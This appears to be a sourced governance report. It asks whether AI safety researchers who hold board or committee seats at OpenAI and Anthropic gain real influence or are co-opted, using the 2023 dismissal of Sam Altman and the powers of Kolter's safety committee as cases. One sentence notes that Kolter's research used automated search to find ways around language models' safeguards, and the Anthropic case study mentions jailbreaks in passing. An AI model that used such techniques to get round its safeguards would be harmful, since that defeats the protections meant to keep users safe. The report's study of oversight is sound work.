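# Do Board Seats at AI Companies Give Safety Researchers Influence, or Co-opt Them?

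## What a seat offers, and how to tell influence from co-optation

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have given some seats in their governing bodies to AI safety researchers, who study how such systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. OpenAI and Anthropic are the two main cases. These researchers sit on boards of directors, on board committees that oversee safety, or on a trust that elects directors. People who share the same worries about AI disagree about the practice. Some think a researcher in the boardroom can change what a company releases and when. Others think the company benefits from the researcher's reputation and faces less criticism from them, without changing what it does.

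In this report, "safety researchers" are university professors who work on AI safety, staff of university centres that study AI policy and risk, and researchers at nonprofits. Helen Toner, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are examples. The term excludes people who were already on a company's staff, because the question is what happens to someone who could have remained an outside critic.

Formal power is what a seat entitles its holder to do. Influence means that the company made a decision differently because the holder was there. People often have one without the other. For example, an adviser with no vote may talk a chief executive out of a release.

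### Five kinds of seat

An adviser has the least formal power. Companies ask advisory boards of outsiders for their opinions but remain free to ignore them, and the adviser sees only what the company chooses to show. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked the ways three US federal programmes (urban renewal, anti-poverty work and Model Cities) involved residents by how much power the residents had over the plan. Advisory committees can fall on the lowest rung, "manipulation". In the extracts printed as Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, this means that officials place people on rubber-stamp committees to engineer their support, and participation turns into public relations. Arnstein designed the ladder to be provocative, and a professor with a secure job is in a far stronger position than a tenant facing demolition. But a seat at an AI company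 can also be judged by its power over the decision, whatever its title.

A board observer attends meetings and receives board papers but cannot vote. The position usually rests on a contract or an invitation, and its terms determine how much the observer sees and whether directors may ask the observer to leave for certain items. The main advantage over an adviser is that an observer can learn of a plan earlier, while the company can still change it.

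OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors serve under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which has the board either manage the business itself or direct the people who do. The commentary in Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, an online law text, describes this as perhaps the most important provision in corporate law, because it gives the power of management to the board rather than the shareholders. The board also chooses the company's officers, including the chief executive, unless the bylaws set another method.

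But that power belongs to the directors as a group. Under the Delaware Code, a majority of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, unless the company's own rules require more. On a hypothetical board of nine with everyone present, a motion needs five votes, so a researcher who wants to block it has to persuade four colleagues to withhold theirs. If only five directors attend, three votes are enough to pass it. A lone dissenter can force the others to meet, because a board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, but they may well outvote her there. A company can legally give a safety researcher a real veto. Its certificate of incorporation (the founding charter) may grant a particular director extra votes, and the charter or bylaws may require more than a simple majority. A company whose safety researcher has no veto has therefore chosen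 not to grant one.

In Delaware, the members of a board committee are directors. The committee can exercise the board's powers as far as the board's resolution or the bylaws allow, which according to Open Casebook can mean almost all of them, though it cannot amend the bylaws or approve most of the matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. On a hypothetical committee of three, a researcher needs one ally to block a motion, instead of the four needed on the full board. A seat on a small safety committee with authority over launches can therefore give the researcher more influence over launches than a seat on the full board. That influence depends almost entirely on how the committee's authority is worded, since a committee with authority to "approve" a launch can refuse it, while one with authority to "review" it can only comment. A board that grants powers by resolution can usually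 take them back by another resolution, unless an agreement with someone outside, such as a state attorney general, prevents it.

The trustee who elects directors is furthest from the daily business but has, in one respect, the most power. A Delaware charter may give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only that class can vote to remove those directors without cause. If a trust holds that class, and the class elects a majority of the board, the trustees decide who controls the company. They do not vote on launches, but they can replace the directors who do. That is a slow and drastic step, and each trustee has to persuade the other trustees first.

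Directors also owe the company a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests ahead of their own, and they must keep its confidential information private. A director who thinks a launch is reckless therefore cannot simply give the test results to a newspaper. Some companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. There, a loyal director has wider grounds for arguing that safety should come before revenue, but must still make that argument in private.

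### The claim for influence and the claim of co-optation

The argument for taking a seat begins with access to information. A critic at a university usually learns about a new AI model when the company announces it, after the decisions have been made. A director can read the safety results beforehand, ask which tests the staff skipped, and vote. She may also be the only board member who can tell a careful evaluation from a superficial one, since investors and former executives seldom have that training. She can have influence even without winning votes, because managers who know that someone competent will read the results have a reason to fix the problem or postpone the launch before the board meets. If this argument is right, outsiders can't see most of a director's influence.

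The opposing case starts with the benefit to the company. Its executives can mention the professor on the board whenever a regulator or journalist asks who checks their safety claims, and the name reassures people even if the professor has never changed anything. The professor stops speaking freely, partly because of confidentiality but much more because colleagues become friends and attacking them publicly becomes embarrassing. Pay may also discourage criticism, since under the Delaware Code the board sets directors' pay unless the company's charter or bylaws restrict it. Whoever fills the seats can pass over the people most likely to object, as researchers have found on ordinary corporate boards. If that happens, the directors' later agreement with management is evidence only of whom the company picked.

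A board seat can give a safety researcher influence and co-opt her at the same time. She might win a month's delay on one dangerous release while her presence helps the company fend off a law that would have delayed ten such releases. Proof that she influenced a decision therefore does not settle whether her taking the seat did more good than harm.

### Selznick and Hirschman

Co-optation became an established idea in social science largely through the sociologist Philip Selznick. His 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots* studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that generated electricity, produced fertiliser and set out to raise living standards across a poor region. The agency needed the cooperation of local institutions that could have blocked it. Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making structure as a means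 of "averting threats to its stability or existence", as given in Betz's 1964 thesis, *Philip Selznick*.

Selznick described two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation that needs to look legitimate or make itself accessible to the public gives outsiders visible positions. These outsiders share only the responsibility for power. They help carry out decisions and take some of the blame for them, while the same people as before make the decisions. In informal co-optation, the organisation has to adjust to pressure from a specific centre of power, so it shares power itself, often without publicising it.

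Co-optation in Selznick's sense could change an organisation a great deal. The Tennessee Valley Authority brought in the region's agricultural interests, who had close contact with farmers and with the powerful Farm Bureau, and Betz recounts that these interests extracted concessions and altered the agency's original goals. Critics of AI companies use the word more narrowly, for bringing in potential opponents in a way that reduces their opposition and leaves the company's conduct as it was. This report uses the narrower meaning from here on, because it is the one that contrasts with influence.

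In Selznick's case, the agriculturalists got their way because they had strength of their own outside the agency. This suggests that a safety researcher's influence on a board may depend on strength independent of the seat, though the case covers only one agency dealing with an organised lobby. A safety researcher brings a reputation, perhaps some allies among the company's staff, and the ability to leave. It is unclear whether that is enough to make a company share power rather than just responsibility, and the answer may depend on how badly the company needs public trust.

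In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of a declining organisation have essentially two responses. They can exit, meaning leave, or use voice, meaning complain or propose changes in the hope of repairing it. A researcher who takes a board seat gains a voice inside the company but gives up much of the voice she had outside. She can still exit, since under the Delaware Code a director may resign at any time by giving written notice. A complaint carries more weight if the listener believes the speaker might leave, so a director who would plainly never resign has less influence.

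Resigning has its own drawbacks as a way to put pressure on a company. A director can do it only once, and the board loses someone who cared enough to object. Confidentiality obligations may also prevent her from explaining why she left, and a resignation letter that cites "other commitments" gives the public no information to act on.

### Four questions for each case

Since titles mislead and motives are hard to see, it helps to put the same four questions to every case.

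1. Could the holder stop something? This is the question about formal power: whether the holder had a vote on the decision at issue, how many allies a refusal required, and whether anyone could overrule the result. It includes the holder's own security. In an ordinary Delaware company the owners of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause, although staggered terms and separately elected classes of director change that.

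2. Did the holder get accurate information? Directors mostly depend on what managers tell them, and the Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. That is sensible, as no director can rerun every safety test. It also means that a board may approve a launch on the strength of a wrong briefing without any director having done anything improper. A veto is worth little to a person who never hears of the problem.

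3. Is there a known decision that changed? A postponed launch or a rewritten safety policy is the most direct evidence, provided that somebody can trace it to the seat-holder. Engineers delay releases for many reasons, and a company has an interest in crediting its overseers with a delay that would have happened anyway.

4. What happened when the holder objected, inside the company or in public? Agreement looks the same whether a director is powerful and satisfied or powerless and polite. Disagreement separates the two. The company may have changed course, or outvoted the objector, or found a way to be rid of her.

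For many of these seats, the fourth question can't be answered because no outsider knows of an objection. Both camps are tempted to interpret that lack of information as support for their own view.

### How much silence proves

If a company's safety committee meets in confidence, a year without a public veto of a launch is weak evidence that the committee is powerless. The following example uses invented numbers to show how weak that evidence is.

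Say that an effective committee would show no public veto in 90% of years. That is a high figure for a plausible reason: such a committee gets its way mostly through private requests, its refusals stay confidential, and in some years no launch deserves a refusal. A powerless committee would show no public veto in 100% of years. Before looking at the record, an observer thinks the two possibilities equally likely, which is to say that the odds are 1 to 1. The rule for updating is to multiply those odds by the ratio of the two percentages:

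$$\text{odds that it is effective} = 1 \times \frac{0.90}{1.00} = 0.90$$

Odds of 0.90 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 47%. The observer began at 50%, so a year of silence counts against the committee but lowers her estimate by only about three percentage points. After five such years, if each is independent of the others, the odds are 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59 to 1, and the probability is about 37%.

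A public veto would be much more informative. In this example a powerless committee never produces one, so a single veto would settle the matter. (Real life is less tidy, as a company could stage a refusal over something trivial.)

The evidence is weak because the refusals are secret. We can change that one assumption and require the committee to publish every refusal, so that an effective committee would go a year without a visible refusal only 40% of the time. A year without one would then lower the observer's confidence that the committee is effective from 50% to 29%. A company that wants outsiders to believe in its safety committee could therefore strengthen its case considerably by publishing what the committee turns down.

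## OpenAI's researcher directors and the dismissal of Sam Altman, 2021 to 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He had his job back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, and joined the board in 2021. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and AI educator, had been a director since November 2018. She fits the term "safety researcher" less well than Toner, but she shared Toner's worries about oversight. Dismissing the chief executive is the strongest power a board has, so the episode is a good test of how much influence their seats gave them.

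Much of what outsiders know about the dismissal comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused them of abandoning the company's nonprofit mission. The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January 2026, and on 6 and 7 May the jury watched video depositions of Toner and McCauley. Both testified under oath, which gives their accounts more weight than a podcast interview. But when they were deposed, they were recalling events from about two years earlier, and they were answering questions chosen by lawyers who were trying to win the case.

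### A board with no shareholders above it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It could not raise enough money in that form to train large models, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns and a legal duty to uphold the nonprofit's mission. That mission was to benefit all humanity by building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in every subject. According to Lawfare, the board controlled the nonprofit, which controlled the subsidiary.

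A nonprofit has no owners, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury, so OpenAI's had no shareholders who could vote its directors out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion in three rounds between 2019 and 2023 but did not have a board seat. Schizer also testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important responsibility of a nonprofit board, and that a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, Piedmont Exedra reported, but his testimony about the board's responsibility for the chief executive described ordinary practice.

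By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (a co-founder and leading scientist). The other three, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer site Quora), were outsiders. With everyone present, a motion needed four votes, so the outsiders could block any motion by voting together but needed at least one insider's vote to pass one.

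McCauley testified that when she joined, she was "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

### What the directors did not know

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she testified, according to the trial blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch on that scale without the directors being told. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she is close to Musk and his lawyers represented her at the trial, but her account agrees with Toner's. In OpenAI's defence,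 many boards do not hear about every product in advance, ChatGPT was a chat interface on a kind of model that developers could already use, and hardly anyone predicted how popular it would become.

The reviews of GPT-4, the more powerful model that followed, are harder to excuse on those grounds. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board, which despite its name was a committee for reviewing releases and had nothing to do with the board of directors. The directors relied on managers to tell them what it had decided. Three incidents troubled them:

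- In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
- A test of GPT-4 went ahead in India without the joint review, and Altman did not tell the directors.
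- Altman claimed that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, did not need the review. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that he had told her this and that it was not true, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*.

McCauley agreed under questioning in her deposition that all three had contributed to the dismissal. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes that part of her testimony and long passages of Toner's deposition.

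The accusation about GPT-4 Turbo comes largely from one person, Murati. Sutskever described the incident in a memo to the outside directors, and McCauley remembered seeing screenshots, but Sutskever had got the screenshots from Murati. She was well placed to make the accusation, since Altman had spoken to her, but Sutskever did not check it with anyone else. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025, he said that he had not spoken about the matter to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was in dispute, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

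In a 2024 interview, Toner made the broader complaint that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, making it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reported that OpenAI rejected her account. If Toner is right, her vote gave her very little influence over the releases she cared most about.

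The board also learned by accident that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. At a dinner, investors and founders asked D'Angelo how the fund was structured. He emailed the board to find out more, and Altman's ownership came out in the replies. Until then, Altman had served as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Altman denies that he misled anyone on purpose. He testified in May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, California Insider reported. When Musk's lawyer put the former directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations, according to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

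### Two small victories and a deadlock

The outside directors changed some decisions before November 2023. Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Will Hurd's political campaign, and he expected Hurd to return to OpenAI's board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him this seemed very inappropriate, and he did not go ahead. In April 2023 Altman told the board by email that D'Angelo should probably step down because Quora's chatbot product had given him too large a conflict of interest. Toner replied that the limit the directors had already agreed on was involvement with a company that trained its own competing models, which Quora did not do. D'Angelo stayed, and seven months later he cast one of the four votes against Altman.

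Toner and her allies had real influence in both cases, since the outcome would probably have been different without them. But both cases concerned the board itself and did not affect what OpenAI released.

The outsiders failed to add another safety expert to the board. The directors considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, who all worked on the risks of advanced AI. Toner testified that Altman stalled, generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds instead, and contributed to a deadlock. A fourth outsider who agreed with Toner would have given the outsiders a majority on a board of seven without an insider's vote, so both sides had a reason to care about the appointment whatever they thought of the candidates.

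### The dispute over "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief that Toner had co-written. Its subject is how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. One method is a costly signal, which is a statement or action that the sender will pay a price for if it fails to follow through. The brief describes four kinds:

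- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience, for instance a public promise to test every model.
- Sunk costs are costs that come with the commitment from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- Instalment costs are ones that the sender will go on paying in the future.
- Reducible costs fall up front, but the sender may earn them back later, as with an investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

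In one case study, on companies that release large language models, Toner and her co-authors discussed Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something about as capable. Toner and her co-authors treated the delay as an instalment cost, and as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off. They also listed criticisms of OpenAI over copyright, labour conditions and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safety controls), and argued that such problems had overshadowed the signals OpenAI sent on purpose.

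The comparison was mild by academic standards, and its criticisms of OpenAI were already public. But it favoured a competitor, and a sitting OpenAI director had co-written it.

Futurism, citing an email seen by the New York Times, reported that Altman met Toner to discuss the paper. In an interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to get her off the board. McCauley's deposition supports part of her account. McCauley agreed that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave, and that this was another reason for dismissing him.

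Like Altman, Sutskever disliked the paper, though he voted with Toner a few weeks later. He testified that he had found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that at one point he had expressed support for removing Toner or asking her to leave. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer also raised Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation connected with Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, is at Anthropic. The lawyer did not say why this mattered, but was presumably implying that Toner's praise of Anthropic was not impartial.

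Directors owe their company loyalty, and most companies would be annoyed if a director publicly praised a competitor's conduct over their own. OpenAI had less reason to object, because it had appointed someone whose job was to publish research on AI policy, and its legal purpose was to benefit humanity rather than to win customers. If a researcher on the board may write about AI companies only when her own comes out well, the public loses an informed critic, and the company has co-opted her without changing anything it does. Toner did not accept that restriction, and she published the paper and kept her seat until November 2023. Altman's objection to the paper remains the clearest known case of an AI company's chief executive holding a director's academic writing against her.

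### Five days in November

According to Toner, the process that led to the dismissal started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. When the outside directors asked him for evidence, Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever told the court that he believed termination was the right response.

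On Thursday 16 November, four of the six directors, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever, signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president.

At a meeting after the announcement, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who described the exchange, thought she had put it even more directly. Her reply was logical, because the nonprofit existed to make AGI benefit humanity and the company was only a means to that end, but it was alarming for OpenAI's employees to hear.

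On Sunday 19 November the board said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. The directors also replaced Murati, who had come to side with Altman, with Emmett Shear, an outsider. That night and the following morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could come back (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*).

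Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered to hire every OpenAI employee, and the company announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. More than 750 employees, over 90% of the staff according to OODA Loop, signed a letter to the board threatening to follow them. Murati's name was first on the list, and Sutskever had signed by the early morning of Monday 20 November. He later said he had changed sides "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed", and denied that he had been worried about losing his shares.

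While Microsoft was discussing the mass hiring, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote in a text exchange that paying the employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. According to Fortune (2023), Toner said in December 2023 that OpenAI had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring Altman back.

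On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. According to Musk's lawyer in court, Altman's conditions included that the old board leave and that Nadella have a say in choosing the new one. Toner and McCauley resigned, Sutskever lost his seat, and D'Angelo stayed. By March 2024 OpenAI had rebuilt the board, mainly with people experienced in running large organisations, and later that year it created a board safety committee. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI during these events, testified that she had worried because the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience as the old ones.

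### Whether safety was the cause

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or out of concerns about the pace of development or the company's finances.

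WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that their first public statement accurately gave their reasons. But it found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted in a hurry and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They had not expected their decision to destabilise the company.

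Toner's account is closer to this than the public argument suggests. In December 2023 she too said Altman's dismissal was about trust, not AI safety. At the trial, the former directors blamed a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The main disagreement is over what the distrust was about. McCauley confirmed six incidents as factors, mostly by answering yes to a lawyer's questions, so neither the wording nor the order is hers. Three concerned safety reviews of GPT-4 releases, one was the failure to appoint a safety expert, and the other two were the launch of ChatGPT and the false report about Toner. The directors seem to have acted because they could no longer believe what they heard about whether products had passed their safety reviews, not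 because they thought a particular product was dangerous. WilmerHale's finding is compatible with that, although a reader could easily take it to mean that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal.

There are also reasons not to treat the review as conclusive. The client was a committee of the new board, whose chair was Bret Taylor. Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the dismissal, and McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially. As she remembered it, Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him. Outsiders cannot judge how much this mattered, because OpenAI released only a summary of the review. Zilis complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

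The verdict in Musk's suit does not settle whether Altman was candid with his directors either. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the suit was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the jury could reject that claim whatever it thought of Altman's candour.

In an article for The Economist on 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued from their experience that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that governments must regulate them. Business Insider reported that they also stood by their decision to remove Altman. Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers published a rebuttal (Anderson 2024, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*). Toner has since called for outside audits of AI companies and an incident-reporting system like the one used for plane crashes. In September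 2024 she told a US Senate subcommittee about a gap between how people talk inside the leading AI companies and how they talk elsewhere (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024).

Their view deserves some weight because OpenAI's structure was about as strong a form of self-governance as a company could adopt, and they had tried to make it work as directors. But both lost their seats, so they have an obvious reason to blame the structure rather than how they handled it.

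### Were the seats powerless, or did the directors misuse them?

On one reading, the seats had only formal power. After Altman and Brockman left, the board had four members, so the three outside directors still had a majority when Sutskever changed sides. No shareholder could overrule them. They gave way because the company they controlled was about to lose nearly all its staff. The nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss executives did not enable it to make engineers stay or Microsoft take its side.

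Holding out would probably not have stopped the work, either. Microsoft already had the right to use OpenAI's technology, apart from AGI, and was offering jobs to the people who had built it. This weakens Toner's argument that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. If OpenAI had collapsed, mostly the same people would have kept building similar models at an ordinary corporation, with no nonprofit board above them.

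The other reading is that the directors had real power and used it badly. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He also admitted relying on second-hand information, and said he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors made Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend the decision. Above all, they asked hundreds of employees to accept the loss of a popular chief executive without giving them an example of what he had done, although they had at least six. Toner described several of them in detail in May 2024, but that was six months too late to make a difference.

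Murati's behaviour suggests that a better explanation might not have been enough. She had supplied much of the evidence, and on the Monday she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". She still signed the letter, as did Sutskever, who had written the memo, because for both of them the danger to the company outweighed the reasons for the dismissal.

But most of the 750 signatories knew none of those reasons, so they were choosing between a leader they knew and directors who would not explain their decision. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". By Toner's account, Murati had wanted the board to legitimise the decision before she would stay on as interim chief executive, and did not see that she was the person who could do so. Field quotes Toner as saying that Murati was checking the direction of the wind and "didn't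 realize that she was the wind". If the directors had secured Murati's public support before the vote and published two or three documented incidents, they might have split the staff. Any attempt to dismiss Altman would have been risky because of the power of the staff and Microsoft, but poor preparation made it much riskier.

The directors might also have had a less drastic option a year earlier. A board that controls a company can order its managers to submit every major release to the directors first, with the safety review results. Such an order would have needed four votes on the board of six, and the insiders might have blocked it. But after ChatGPT launched, the board was larger and, if Zilis remembers correctly, every member was alarmed, so the order may have had enough votes. Under such an order, releasing a model without telling the directors would have clearly breached it, which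 is much easier to explain to employees than a loss of trust.

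## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee under Zico Kolter, 2024 to 2026

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had often heard about OpenAI's releases late, or had heard something untrue about them. In September 2024, OpenAI gave the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a group of directors, regular briefings before major releases and the authority to delay them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California have protected the SSC's powers since October 2025.

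### From recommendations to a power to delay

OpenAI formed the committee on 28 May 2024, a few weeks after it closed the team working on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who had led that team, left and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*).

The committee's first members were four directors (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman) and five employees, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations, which the full board could accept or reject. Altman, the chief executive, was therefore helping to judge how his own company handled safety, alongside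 people who worked for him.

Kolter joined the board and the committee on 8 August. On 16 September OpenAI published the outcome of the review in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The board adopted a recommendation to make the committee independent. Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer on it.

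The committee also gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But OpenAI said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which leaves it unclear whether its four directors could delay a model by themselves. OpenAI also said the committee had reviewed the safety results for o1, its newest model at the time, and the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch. That review could have been anything from a thorough examination to a short presentation.

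### How OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon presented Kolter

When Kolter joined the board, OpenAI (2024) said it was "strengthening our governance with expertise in AI safety and alignment" (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend). The claim about his expertise was fair. In 2023 his team showed that an automated search could find ways around the safeguards of large language models, so he knows from his own research how a model can pass a safety test and still be unsafe, a kind of knowledge few directors have about their company's main product.

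Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*, repeated much of OpenAI's text almost word for word, including the description of Kolter as "an invaluable technical director". In it, Kolter added that he looked forward to helping "guide the amazing work being done at OpenAI". Such announcements are always warm, so this one isn't proof of co-optation, but it does show how quickly a company can gain from a university's reputation. In August 2024 the committee could only make recommendations, so OpenAI benefited from Kolter's reputation before he had any power to delay a release.

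Both announcements disclosed his business ties. He had been chief data scientist at C3.ai, an AI software company, and was then chief expert at Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. The Gray Swan tie matters most because AI developers are natural customers for such a firm. If OpenAI hired it, Kolter would be judging the releases of a company that paid a firm he advised. There is no evidence that the tie has affected a decision. Neither announcement gives his pay as a director or says whether he would withdraw from matters involving Gray Swan. On the other hand, he has a senior university post and presumably doesn't need OpenAI's money, which makes it easier for him to object or resign.

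Kolter also looks independent compared with his fellow directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two groups that want the nonprofit to keep firm control of OpenAI, found that six of the ten directors on the nonprofit's board had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. It did not count Kolter among the six, but it did count D'Angelo, who serves with him on the committee, because his company Quora is a major OpenAI customer.

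### What the attorneys general secured

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had grounds to intervene. Because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, that state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents its intended beneficiaries, who are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that operate or hold assets in his state.

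After talks with both, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation (PBC). The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. The next day Jennings said she would not object to the restructuring either, and listed her conditions in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Their terms for the committee are largely the same:

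- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and cannot move to the company.
- It oversees and reviews the safety and security processes for developing and deploying models, across the nonprofit and the businesses it controls.
- It can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the financial interests of stockholders. In the California memorandum this rule also covers the decisions of the committee's members.
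- The chair is a director of the nonprofit and not of the company. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information that its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given on safety.

The power to halt the release of a model that has passed its tests is especially useful to an expert chair like Kolter, because he can object that the tests were not good enough. Without that power, managers could answer any concern by pointing to the results.

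Neither document gives a reason for keeping the chair off the company's board, but a sensible one is that it keeps him from judging launches he has already supported. A company director has to consider profit on most questions and would help approve the business plan that a launch is part of. As an observer, Kolter avoids that conflict, but he has no vote on the company's budget, its executives or the size of its safety teams. He does vote on the nonprofit's board, which appoints and can remove the company's directors, but in early September 2026 the other nine members of that board were all company directors too.

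The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, appears to meet that condition. He joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026 and is only an observer on the company's board, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

The California memorandum is between Bonta's office and OpenAI's nonprofit. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both must consent in writing to end the agreement. The memorandum does not give Kolter, employees or members of the public the right to sue, and it sets no penalty for a breach. If the company ignored an order from the committee, the nonprofit could try to enforce its own contract with the company, but nearly all the directors voting on that would also be directors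 of the company. If the nonprofit did not act, the committee's members would have to persuade an attorney general to do so.

Bonta's office might not know there was anything to act on. OpenAI has to give it the contract that sets out the SSC's rights, and advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Some of the nonprofit's directors must be available to meet the office twice a year, but they sit on a separate mission and strategy committee. OpenAI does not have to report what the SSC decides, so the SSC could stop using its powers altogether without OpenAI breaking any of these disclosure rules.

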